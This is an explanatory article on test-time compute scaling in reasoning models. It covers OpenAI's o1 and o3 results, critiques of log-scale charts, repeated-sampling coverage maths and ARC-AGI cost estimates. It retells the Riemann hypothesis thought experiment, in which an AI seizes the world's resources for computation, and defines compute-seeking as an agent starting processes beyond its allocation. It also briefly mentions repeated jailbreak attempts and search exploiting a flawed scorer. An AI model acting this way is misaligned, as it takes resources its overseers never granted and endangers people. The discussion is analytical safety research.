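# Test-time compute scaling in reasoning models and the demand for computing power

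## What inference compute is, and why an AI might want more of it

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. It became a distinct topic with the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, with charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of thinking time. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 followed within months.

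If a model gives better answers the longer it runs, companies may have a reason to buy more chips. An AI given a hard problem might also have a reason to try to take over computing resources for itself, which is an older worry in AI safety. Both inferences depend on what the extra computation does, how much of it each improvement requires, and who decides to use it.

### Tokens, training and inference

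A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. It writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it performs a long calculation on the text so far, using a fixed set of numbers called parameters, and then adds the token to the text for the next step. The calculation takes about the same amount of work for an easy token as for a hard one, so inference compute is usually measured in tokens.

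Training sets the parameters. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to make its predictions better. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and answering at two. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Training it takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and a 1,000-token answer about 2 × 10¹⁴, so 30 billion answers use as much computation as the whole training run. A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day gets there in a month. If the model writes 10,000 tokens per question instead, it gets there in three days. (The rule is rough, and leaves out the extra work that very long texts require.)

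Training a model is a one-time cost for the developer, but inference costs money with every question. A user or developer can also adjust the amount of inference, using a thousand tokens on one question and a million on the next with the same model.

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model write down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. A model that must give the answer to 37 × 48 immediately can do very little computation first. If it first writes that 37 × 40 is 1,480 and that 37 × 8 is 296, only an addition remains, and it can refer back to the written steps as it generates later tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early work found chains of thought improved results on arithmetic, symbolic and commonsense tasks. At that stage, researchers got ordinary models to write the steps just by prompting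 for them.

Developers train models to write out their reasoning mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known numerical answer or a piece of code that has to pass tests. If a model writes sixteen attempts at a problem and four reach the right number, the adjustment makes text like those four more likely, including the reasoning, even though nobody has graded the reasoning. Training methods differ between models. Hariri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to draw out long reasoning in R1, while the makers of Phi-4-reasoning used curated examples of worked solutions and added reinforcement learning only in a "plus" version. The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and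 a control for how much reasoning to allow.

### One long attempt or many

A model's possible replies to a question form a tree, with the question as the root, each possible next token as a branch, and each finished answer as a leaf. Hariri and colleagues classify the ways of using inference compute in terms of this tree.

Sequential scaling means letting one line of reasoning run longer. A controlling program can let the text continue, block the marker that would end it, insert a criticism for the model to respond to, or stop it. This is easy to organise because all the extra compute goes into a single answer. But if the model makes an early mistake, the system has no other line of reasoning to fall back on, so it recovers only if the model corrects itself later in the same text.

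Parallel scaling means running many attempts or agents and then selecting or combining their results. In the plainest version the attempts have no contact with each other until all of them are complete. If each one independently solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is just under 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, and success is almost certain with a thousand. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems solved by at least one of *k* attempts.

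High coverage is of little use without a way to tell which attempt is right. A common way to choose is a vote, in which the most frequent answer wins. A vote would fail in the example just given, because a wrong answer that appears in 5% of attempts beats a right answer that appears in 1%, and running more attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A program that checks each attempt does much better, because it can pick out the single correct one among a hundred. Where no such program exists, developers often use a second model trained to score answers.

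Both kinds of checking can go wrong when there are many attempts. A checker that misses some errors accepts more false solutions as the number of attempts grows, and picking the highest-scoring answer from a large set favours answers that the scorer overrates. Hariri and colleagues cite several studies in which choosing the best of *N* attempts gave worse results once *N* became large. Selection also takes compute. A method that compares every attempt with every other needs about *N*² comparisons, or roughly ten thousand for a hundred attempts.

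Some systems score partial solutions before the attempts finish, then extend the promising ones and abandon the rest, as a chess program does with lines of play. Many practical systems combine this with a final vote or check.

A thousand tokens in one chain and a hundred tokens in each of ten chains use about the same amount of compute but can give quite different results. Hariri and colleagues therefore object to treating budgets of the same size as interchangeable. They argue that a score depends on the whole setup, including the model, the prompt, the selection method and the stopping rule. They define a scaling curve as the expected score at each budget, and point out that the curve need not rise as the budget grows.

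### Logarithmic returns

Where the curve does go up, it often has a particular shape over much of its range. Each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points. These are logarithmic returns, and the formula is

accuracy = *a* + *b* ln *C*

Here *C* is the compute used per question, ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the data, with *b* measuring how steeply accuracy responds to compute. Differentiating the formula gives *b*/*C*, the gain in accuracy from one more unit of compute. This gain halves each time *C* doubles, but it never reaches zero.

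To take invented numbers, suppose a model scores 20% on a test using 1,000 tokens per question, each tenfold increase in tokens adds 15 percentage points, and a million tokens cost $10.

| Tokens per question | Cost per question | Accuracy | Cost of each point gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.01 | 20% | |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | 35% | $0.006 |
| 100,000 | $1 | 50% | $0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | 65% | $0.60 |
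| 10,000,000 | $100 | 80% | $6 |

On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, these five results lie on a straight line, which looks like steady progress. On an ordinary axis one metre long, the first four would fall within the leftmost ten centimetres. The curve would rise steeply to 65% there, then gain 15 more points over the remaining ninety centimetres.

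Turning the formula round shows the cost directly:

*C* = e^((accuracy − *a*)/*b*)

Compute is an exponential function of accuracy. In the example, *b* is about 6.5, so each further point of accuracy requires about 17% more compute than the last. That increase costs a fraction of a cent per question at the top of the table and about $17 at the bottom.

The formula cannot hold indefinitely. One more row would give 95% for $1,000, and the row after that would give an impossible 110%. A real curve has to flatten before then, and may flatten much earlier if the remaining questions are beyond the model or the test contains errors. The price of compute can also change. If the price of a million tokens fell from $10 to $1, the same money would buy 15 more points, though the shape of the curve would be the same.

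### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

Long before reasoning models, writers on AI told a story about a machine that wanted more computing power. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns all the matter it can reach into computers to work on the problem, killing humanity in the process. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, stayed open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026.

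The idea is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that Minsky once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which Minsky compared two kinds of intermediate step: a thirsty baby might learn to talk so that it can ask for water, and a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn everything in the universe into computers. Both accounts are second-hand, and Drexler's doesn't mention the Riemann hypothesis, but they make it plausible that the idea was Minsky's, whichever problem he first used to illustrate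 it.

The name and the best-known version come from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study of how to design an AI with benevolent goals. Yudkowsky's machine converts the solar system into computronium, a hypothetical material that JoshuaFox, in *Computronium*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, describes as matter in the best possible arrangement for computing. Yudkowsky calls this a "subgoal stomp", an error in which a step towards a goal destroys the goal it was supposed to serve, and compares it to putting on your shoes before your socks. A well-designed AI would be working on the hypothesis only because a person had asked it to, and fulfilling people's requests would be one part of its purpose. Killing everyone would defeat that purpose, and probably also the original request, since nobody would be left to receive the proof.

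Yudkowsky sees two ways this could happen. In one, the AI fails to look far enough ahead, either because it spends too little effort checking the consequences or because it doesn't know enough to see that people would object. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely to end in catastrophe. Even a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan affects would flag it for closer scrutiny, and an AI clever enough to dismantle the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm. Smaller mistakes of the same kind should also have turned up in the laboratory first.

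In the other, the designers make the proof the AI's highest goal, perhaps its only one. Judged by that goal, the AI makes no mistake. The designers wanted the proof as a means to something else but didn't give the AI that context, including that they did not want the proof badly enough to kill six billion people. Yudkowsky says doing this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but adds that subtler versions of the proposal are common among people who want to keep AIs under control by giving them fixed orders.

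The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story a year later in *Existential Risks* (2002), which lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could come to a sudden end. In his version, an AI told to solve an unnamed mathematical problem turns the solar system into "a giant calculating device" and kills the person who asked the question. Bostrom's explanation matches the second of Yudkowsky's routes, in which the programmers mistakenly promote a subgoal to a supergoal.

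### Returns, demand and compute-seeking

An AI's "appetite" for compute may mean any of three things. One is that more compute gives better answers, which researchers can test by running a model with different amounts of compute and plotting the scores.

They may mean that someone therefore wants to buy more. This is a claim about demand, and it depends on what a better answer is worth, which a scaling curve doesn't show. Suppose a buyer uses the invented model from the table, and a wrong answer is worth nothing to them. The buyer should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected value. With these numbers, they should spend about 6.5% of the value of a right answer, which is 65 cents on a question worth $10 and $65 on a question worth $1,000, even though the scaling curve is the same for both questions.

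Or they may mean that the system itself acts to get more compute than it was given, which is called compute-seeking. An AI agent would be doing this if it started extra processes on machines outside its allocation. A model that writes a million tokens because its operator allowed a million is not seeking compute, and neither is a model that learned in training to reason at length but stays within its limit. Evidence of compute-seeking has to come from what a system does when more compute is within its reach, not from a rising curve or a growing budget.

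In the Riemann story, all three claims are true of one machine: more computing power brings the proof closer, nobody has to decide whether the proof is worth the resources, and the AI takes those resources itself. Real systems usually divide the roles among a model that produces the answers, a company or customer that pays for the computation, and an operator that sets the limit. We therefore need to test each case below against all three claims by asking whether the extra compute improved the answers, who chose to pay for it, and whether the system did anything to get more.

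## OpenAI's o1 and the logarithmic returns to thinking time

Much of the interest in test-time compute goes back to two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. Both show the model's accuracy on AIME, a fifteen-question qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. One chart plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute o1 used to answer. In both, accuracy rises steadily with compute on a logarithmic scale, but the compute axes have no numbers.

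The vertical axis is pass@1, the share of problems the model gets right when it gives a single answer. The second chart is therefore evidence that longer thinking improved o1's individual answers, not just that OpenAI could pick a good answer out of many. But the compute axis has no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the dots span a tenfold or a thousandfold increase in compute, or how many points each doubling added. OpenAI also did not explain how it varied the model's thinking time, and the chart includes no other models for comparison.

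The training chart has the same gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, reports in *How far can reasoning models scale* that the amount of reasoning training behind o1 is unknown, although OpenAI has said that o3 used ten times as much. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two kinds of scaling using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models. He estimates that a gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord expects training increases of that size to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then have to come from models writing more tokens per question, which customers or developers pay for every time.

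OpenAI chose how long o1 thought in these tests, so the charts provide no evidence about whether the model would try to get more compute for itself.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, tested the new model within a day of its release. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview, the early version OpenAI had made public, solved 21.2% of 400 public puzzles, compared with 9% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and 21% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The run took 70 hours with o1-preview and 30 minutes with the older models, a ratio of 140 to 1. However, ARC Prize's table gives average times per puzzle of 4.2 and 0.3 minutes, a ratio of only 14 to 1. Delays, or running several puzzles at once, would change the length of a run without changing the work done, so the smaller ratio is probably the better guide to compute. On either figure, o1-preview took far longer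 than Claude to reach about the same score.

ARC Prize concluded that a single score no longer describes a system like o1, because the score depends on how much compute the system is allowed to use. OpenAI had set the released model to one level of thinking, which it did not disclose and developers could not change.

### Ord's objection to log-x charts

In January 2025 Ord published *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* with the research organisation Forethought, arguing that many people had misread the o1 charts. Readers are used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as those showing transistor counts doubling every couple of years. A straight line on those charts means exponential growth, which looks more modest than it is. A logarithmic horizontal axis has the opposite effect. Ord finds the exponential increase in computing power behind the o1 line disappointing, and thinks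 the chart makes it look like healthy progress.

Exponentially rising cost is also, in Ord's words, "the characteristic signature of brute force", which means repeating a basic method until it happens to work. For comparison, Ord looked at *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024), in which ordinary language models attempted the same problems up to thousands of times. The resulting curves also look straight between about 20% and 80%, so we can't tell from the shape of the o1 chart whether o1 does better than repeated guessing. Ord guesses that it does, because otherwise it is hard to see why OpenAI took so long to develop it.

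ARC Prize had already noticed that o1's scaling resembled an earlier result by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He had reached 43% on ARC Prize's puzzles by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each one and checking them against the puzzle's worked examples. His accuracy also rose with the logarithm of the number of programs. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

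Ord thinks good progress would change the shape of the curve, by raising its ceiling or making its slope steeper. Moving the curve to the left only makes the same scores cheaper by a constant factor, and Ord expected ordinary progress to make o3's most expensive setting cheaper in this way within about five years. Ord's example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. The computation needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent, so the line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis is twice as steep. Ord suggests that companies plot brute force and human performance on the same axes as their models.

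That would be a much more informative chart than the one OpenAI published. Ord is also right about the cost of each point. But whether the returns are disappointing depends on the starting cost as well as the slope. If the curve starts at a fraction of a cent, the cost can multiply several times and still be acceptable. The data from repeated sampling also suggest that the straight line comes partly from the exam, not just the model.

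### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Brown and colleagues set out to measure how coverage grows with the number of attempts. They used five tests:

- GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems
- MATH, a harder set of competition problems
- MiniF2F-MATH, in which the model writes formal proofs that a program called Lean can check
- CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems
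- SWE-bench Lite, in which the model repairs real faults in open-source software

On the first four, the researchers ran two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model 10,000 times per problem. Each attempt ran independently from the same prompt, and the attempts differed only because the model picks each token partly at random. On SWE-bench Lite, the researchers used a DeepSeek model and stopped at 250 attempts to limit the cost.

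Coverage rose smoothly on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The best published system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Very weak models gained even more in relative terms. The tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% within 10,000. But none of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained too little code.

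Repeated sampling with one model could also solve more issues for less money than a single attempt with another. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why the line is straight

For a single problem, the coverage formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives an S-shaped curve, not a long straight line, when plotted against the logarithm of *k*. Coverage stays near zero until *k* approaches 1/*p*, climbs from 10% to 90% as *k* increases about twentyfold, and then levels off.

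The problems on a test can vary enormously in difficulty, however. The table shows the chance of solving each problem on a hypothetical test of five, each ten times harder than the last, and the average over all five.

| Attempts | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |
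| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

From 10 attempts to 10,000, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points to coverage, because it brings one more problem within reach and each problem is a fifth of the test. The curve flattens once the hardest problem is within reach. If all five problems had the same *p*, and the average on the first attempt were still 2%, coverage would reach 89% after 100 attempts instead of 35%.

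The straight line therefore requires difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the exact condition for a closely related curve. Brown's team had found that average coverage often follows

−log(coverage) ≈ *a k*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the test. When coverage is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power of *k*. This was puzzling, because on each individual problem the chance of failure shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that for large *k* the average follows a power law with exponent *b* when the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), and, under mild assumptions, only then.

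Each tenfold step up in difficulty therefore has 10^(−*b*) times as many problems as the one before. With *b* = 0.3, each step has half as many, and each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share still unsolved. As *b* approaches zero, the number of problems in each step becomes equal, as in the table, and the curve approaches a straight line over its middle range.

Schaeffer's team tested this condition on Pythia models solving 128 MATH problems and on repeated attempts to trick several commercial models into answering 159 harmful requests. In both cases, the curve for each problem or request was exponential, and the spread of difficulties had the long tail that the theory requires. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attacks on it succeeded for every request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no tail of very hard cases, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

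*DecompRL* (2026), a study of code generation, describes the same relationship by measuring a problem's difficulty as −log *p*. A coverage curve on a logarithmic axis is then roughly a running count of the problems up to each level of difficulty. The formula from Brown's team corresponds to a Gumbel distribution of difficulty, which statisticians use for the largest of several random quantities. This would make sense if a problem can be hard in several ways and the worst of them determines its overall difficulty.

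This derivation covers repeated attempts, while the o1 chart shows one model thinking for longer. If the amount of reasoning that problems need also varies over orders of magnitude, accuracy would rise with the logarithm of thinking time for the same reason. OpenAI published no results for individual problems that could be used to test this. Still, the derivation suggests caution in interpreting a straight line. A method that needs a tenth as many attempts as brute force on every problem would produce the same line, shifted to the left, and the same model would produce a much steeper curve on a test with problems of similar difficulty.

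### Finding the right answer without a checker

On MATH, the coverage of the smaller Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. To pick out the right attempts, Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, a second model that scored each answer, and a combination of the two. With the same hundredfold increase in compute, the largest improvement from any of these methods was less than one point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

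A vote can do no better than the model's most common answer, however many attempts there are. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling and measure it on published records of repeated sampling. When a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, at least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. On GSM8K, a larger Llama model got at least one correct answer to every problem, but voting stopped at 87%.

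Bay and Yearick also found that voting can select the right answer without a majority. In the 500-problem data, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but voting solved many more because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A correct answer that appears in 30% of attempts can therefore still be the most common one.

OpenAI's figures for o1 show that the gain from sampling many answers depends on the selection method and the subject. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring model ranked 1,000. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a vote among 64 answers raised the overall score only from 77.3% to 78.0% and slightly lowered the score on the biology questions.

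OpenAI also tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model was allowed 50 submissions per problem, the same as human contestants. It scored 213 points when tests and a scoring model were used to choose the submissions, and an average of 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Selection was unnecessary in that case because the contest's grader checked every submission and gave credit for any correct solution among them.

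Graders have flaws too. In *Large Language Monkeys*, 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results when rerun on the same code. On CodeContests, the tests rejected at least one correct solution for 35 of 122 problems. Better checkers may be possible for mathematics. When Brown's team read 105 of the chains of thought behind correct GSM8K answers, over 90% were sound, even on problems the model rarely solved, so a good enough checker would usually have sound reasoning to recognise.

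### Dividing a budget by difficulty

If difficulty varies this much, using compute the same way on every question is wasteful. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, were among the first to measure how much compute a better allocation could save. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the MATH benchmark and sorted the questions into five groups by how often the model got them right in 2,048 attempts. Then, for a given compute budget per question, they picked the method for each group that had worked best on other questions in that group.

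The best method depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions the model did best by revising one answer repeatedly, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Search guided by a scoring model helped on moderately hard questions but made results on easy ones worse as the compute budget grew, apparently because it found answers that exploited faults in the scorer. The usual approach is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. By choosing the method to suit the difficulty, Snell and colleagues equalled or nearly equalled that approach with as little as a quarter of the compute, matching 64 attempts with 16 in one experiment and 256 with 64 in another.

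On the hardest fifth of questions, no method made much progress, and training a larger model was a better use of compute. On questions where the small model already had some success, extra test-time compute could let it beat a model fourteen times larger, especially if the model would answer relatively few questions over its lifetime. The savings are smaller than they look, because the comparison leaves out the compute for the 2,048 attempts used to judge each question's difficulty.

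Later work supports the idea that no one method is best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best approach depends on the model and the scorer as well as the question, and that a one-billion-parameter model using the right approach can beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight models and found that no method was best in every setting.

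Developers can also plan for repeated sampling before they train a model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to 106 small models, with separate limits on the compute for training and for answering. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so it can make more attempts within the same limit. They found that developers who expect to sample many times should train much smaller models on much more text than the standard formulas recommend. They measured coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, so the advice assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer.

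Snell's team chose how to spend a fixed amount on each question. A developer can also move attempts from one question to another, and many systems give the hardest questions the most. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, shows when that is a mistake. If a question has already had *k* attempts in the plan, one more raises its chance of being solved by

*p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ

After *k* attempts, the expected gain from one more is largest when the success rate per attempt, *p*, is 1/(*k* + 1). A sixteenth attempt adds about 2.4 percentage points for a question with a 6% success rate, but only 0.1 points at a success rate of 0.1%, and almost nothing at 50%, because earlier attempts have probably solved it. The best plan therefore gives most attempts to questions of middling difficulty and abandons those with almost no chance of being solved.

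Bae tested this on stored attempts, including those from *Large Language Monkeys*, with an average of 16 attempts per question. The best published rule for favouring hard questions achieved at least half of the possible improvement over equal shares on tests that a model mostly solved, but at most 13% on tests that it mostly failed, even when the rule used the true success rates.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that 15 to 20 times the compute raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy tasks, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones. The large gain on hard tasks is compatible with Bae's formula, which puts the best returns for a budget of that size at success rates of around 5% to 6%, because the model already solved 8.4% of those tasks without the extra compute.

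Most of the difficulty is in knowing which questions are hopeless. When a program could check answers and Bae had records of a related model's past attempts at the same questions, adjusting the plan raised the share solved on the hardest test from 14% to 27%. That gain almost disappeared if the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers. Without records of past attempts, no plan Bae tested did better than taking the unsolved questions in turn. Having other AI models judge difficulty from the questions' wording added at most 1.7 points on the hardest tests.

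The model's own confidence has not proved a much better guide. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), a system that used confidence signals to choose a reasoning method scored 85.58%, slightly below the 85.83% of an ordinary chain of thought. Training may work better, as when Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, trained models to stop when further tokens would add too little accuracy to justify the computation. This cut token use on easy tasks by over 60% while keeping accuracy high.

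Without that kind of training, models seem poor at dividing compute themselves. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams with a point value beside each question and one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order printed, regardless of point value. In exams of twenty questions, the five models the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average. When told to plan, the models spread their tokens more evenly but did not direct more of them to the questions worth the most points.

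## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI and the price of the last few points

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's next model, o3, and published the kind of compute figures missing from the o1 charts. It reported how many attempts and tokens the model used and estimated the cost. The test covered only two levels of compute, but that is enough to work out how many extra puzzles the model solved at the higher level and what each one cost.

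The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of small grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to extend each line until it meets an obstacle. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every square is right. The puzzles require almost no knowledge of the world, and the rules vary, so memorising one solution helps little with the next.

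People do well on ARC-AGI puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the organisation's annual contest, says that two people who tried the private evaluation puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. Language models had done badly before o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the report on the December test, gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The best o1 result was about 32%.

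ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 100 "semi-private" puzzles. It does not publish these puzzles, but it has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's models. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model at two settings.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
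| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives an average of about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so all the extra compute in the larger run went into parallel scaling rather than the longer thinking shown in the o1 chart. Time per puzzle rose only about tenfold, presumably because many attempts ran at once.

OpenAI did not explain how it turned 1,024 attempts into an answer. ARC Prize guessed that the system searched through possible chains of thought and used a second model to judge which were promising, but said this was speculation. The attempts were equal in length, which is equally consistent with the system making independent attempts and then taking a vote.

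### The preview and the released o3

OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's public training set. ARC Prize had no results for a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the score came from practice on similar puzzles.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. It was smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and product use. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released model would offer less test-time compute than the preview had used. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

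At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the answers were mostly to the easier puzzles. Answers that took longer were more often wrong, probably because the puzzles were harder. On puzzles it solved at both the medium and high settings, o3 used more tokens at high to reach the same answer.

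In his essay for Forethought, Ord pointed out that nobody had run o1 and the o3 preview at the same cost. The smaller o3 run used more than ten times as much compute as the cheapest o1 run, and the larger one more than a thousand times as much. That difference, and the preview's training on ARC puzzles, made the jump from 32% to 88% only weak evidence that o3 was the better model. The released o3 provides stronger evidence. OpenAI says it did not train this version directly on the puzzles, and it scored 53%, well above the 30% or so where ARC Prize had seen ordinary chain-of-thought models level off. The model had improved, though by less than the December scores suggested.

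### Three prices for the same tokens

The cost estimate for the larger run has changed twice since ARC Prize first published it, by up to a factor of ten, although the number of tokens has stayed the same. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price.

| Date of estimate | Basis | Price per million tokens | Smaller run, per puzzle | Larger run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
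| December 2024 | First estimate | about $50 | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | Price of o1-pro | $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | Price of o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The March revision made news, with a figure of around $30,000 a puzzle. Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, told TechCrunch, in a story that BusinessGhana reprinted, that o1-pro was a closer guide to o3's true cost because of the amount of test-time compute it used, and called it a proxy until OpenAI announced a price. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next set of puzzles, gives another pair of figures, $200 and $20,000. These are hard to reconcile, since the second is 100 times the first but the larger run used about 170 times as many tokens as the smaller.

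The choice of price also affected the rankings. ARC Prize gave the smaller run first place on its public leaderboard because it cost less than the $10,000 limit. At o1-pro's price, the same 33.5 million tokens would have cost $20,100, about twice the limit.

All three estimates use retail prices, as ARC Prize's testing policy requires. Retail prices include the seller's margin, so OpenAI probably spent less than these amounts on chips and electricity.

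### The cost of each extra puzzle

Between the two runs, compute rose by a factor of 172, by ARC Prize's count, and the score rose by 11.8 points. If the returns were logarithmic, that is

11.8 / log₁₀(172) ≈ 5.3 points

for each tenfold increase in compute. Put the other way round, compute had to grow by about 55% for each further point.

At the current estimate, the larger run cost about $453,000 more than the smaller one and solved 11.8 more puzzles, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle. The smaller run cost about $35 for each puzzle it solved. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

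The $38,000 is an average over a very wide range. If the score rose linearly with the logarithm of cost between the two runs, the first additional puzzle cost about $1,500 and the last about $160,000.

If the same line continued to 100%, the remaining 12.5 points would require another increase in compute of about 230 times. That would mean some 240,000 attempts at each puzzle, costing roughly $1 million per puzzle and over $100 million for the set.

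Two points cannot support that forecast, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points whether or not the real relationship is straight. Brown and colleagues' formula for repeated sampling can also fit both scores, but it reaches 95% at about $3.7 million a puzzle, compared with about $120,000 for the straight line, and it never reaches 100%.

The slope is also uncertain, because 100 puzzles is a small sample. Even if the larger run solved every puzzle that the smaller one did, chance alone would leave a plausible range of about 2.5 to 8 points per tenfold increase. The straight line would reach 100% at anywhere from about $160,000 to several hundred million dollars a puzzle.

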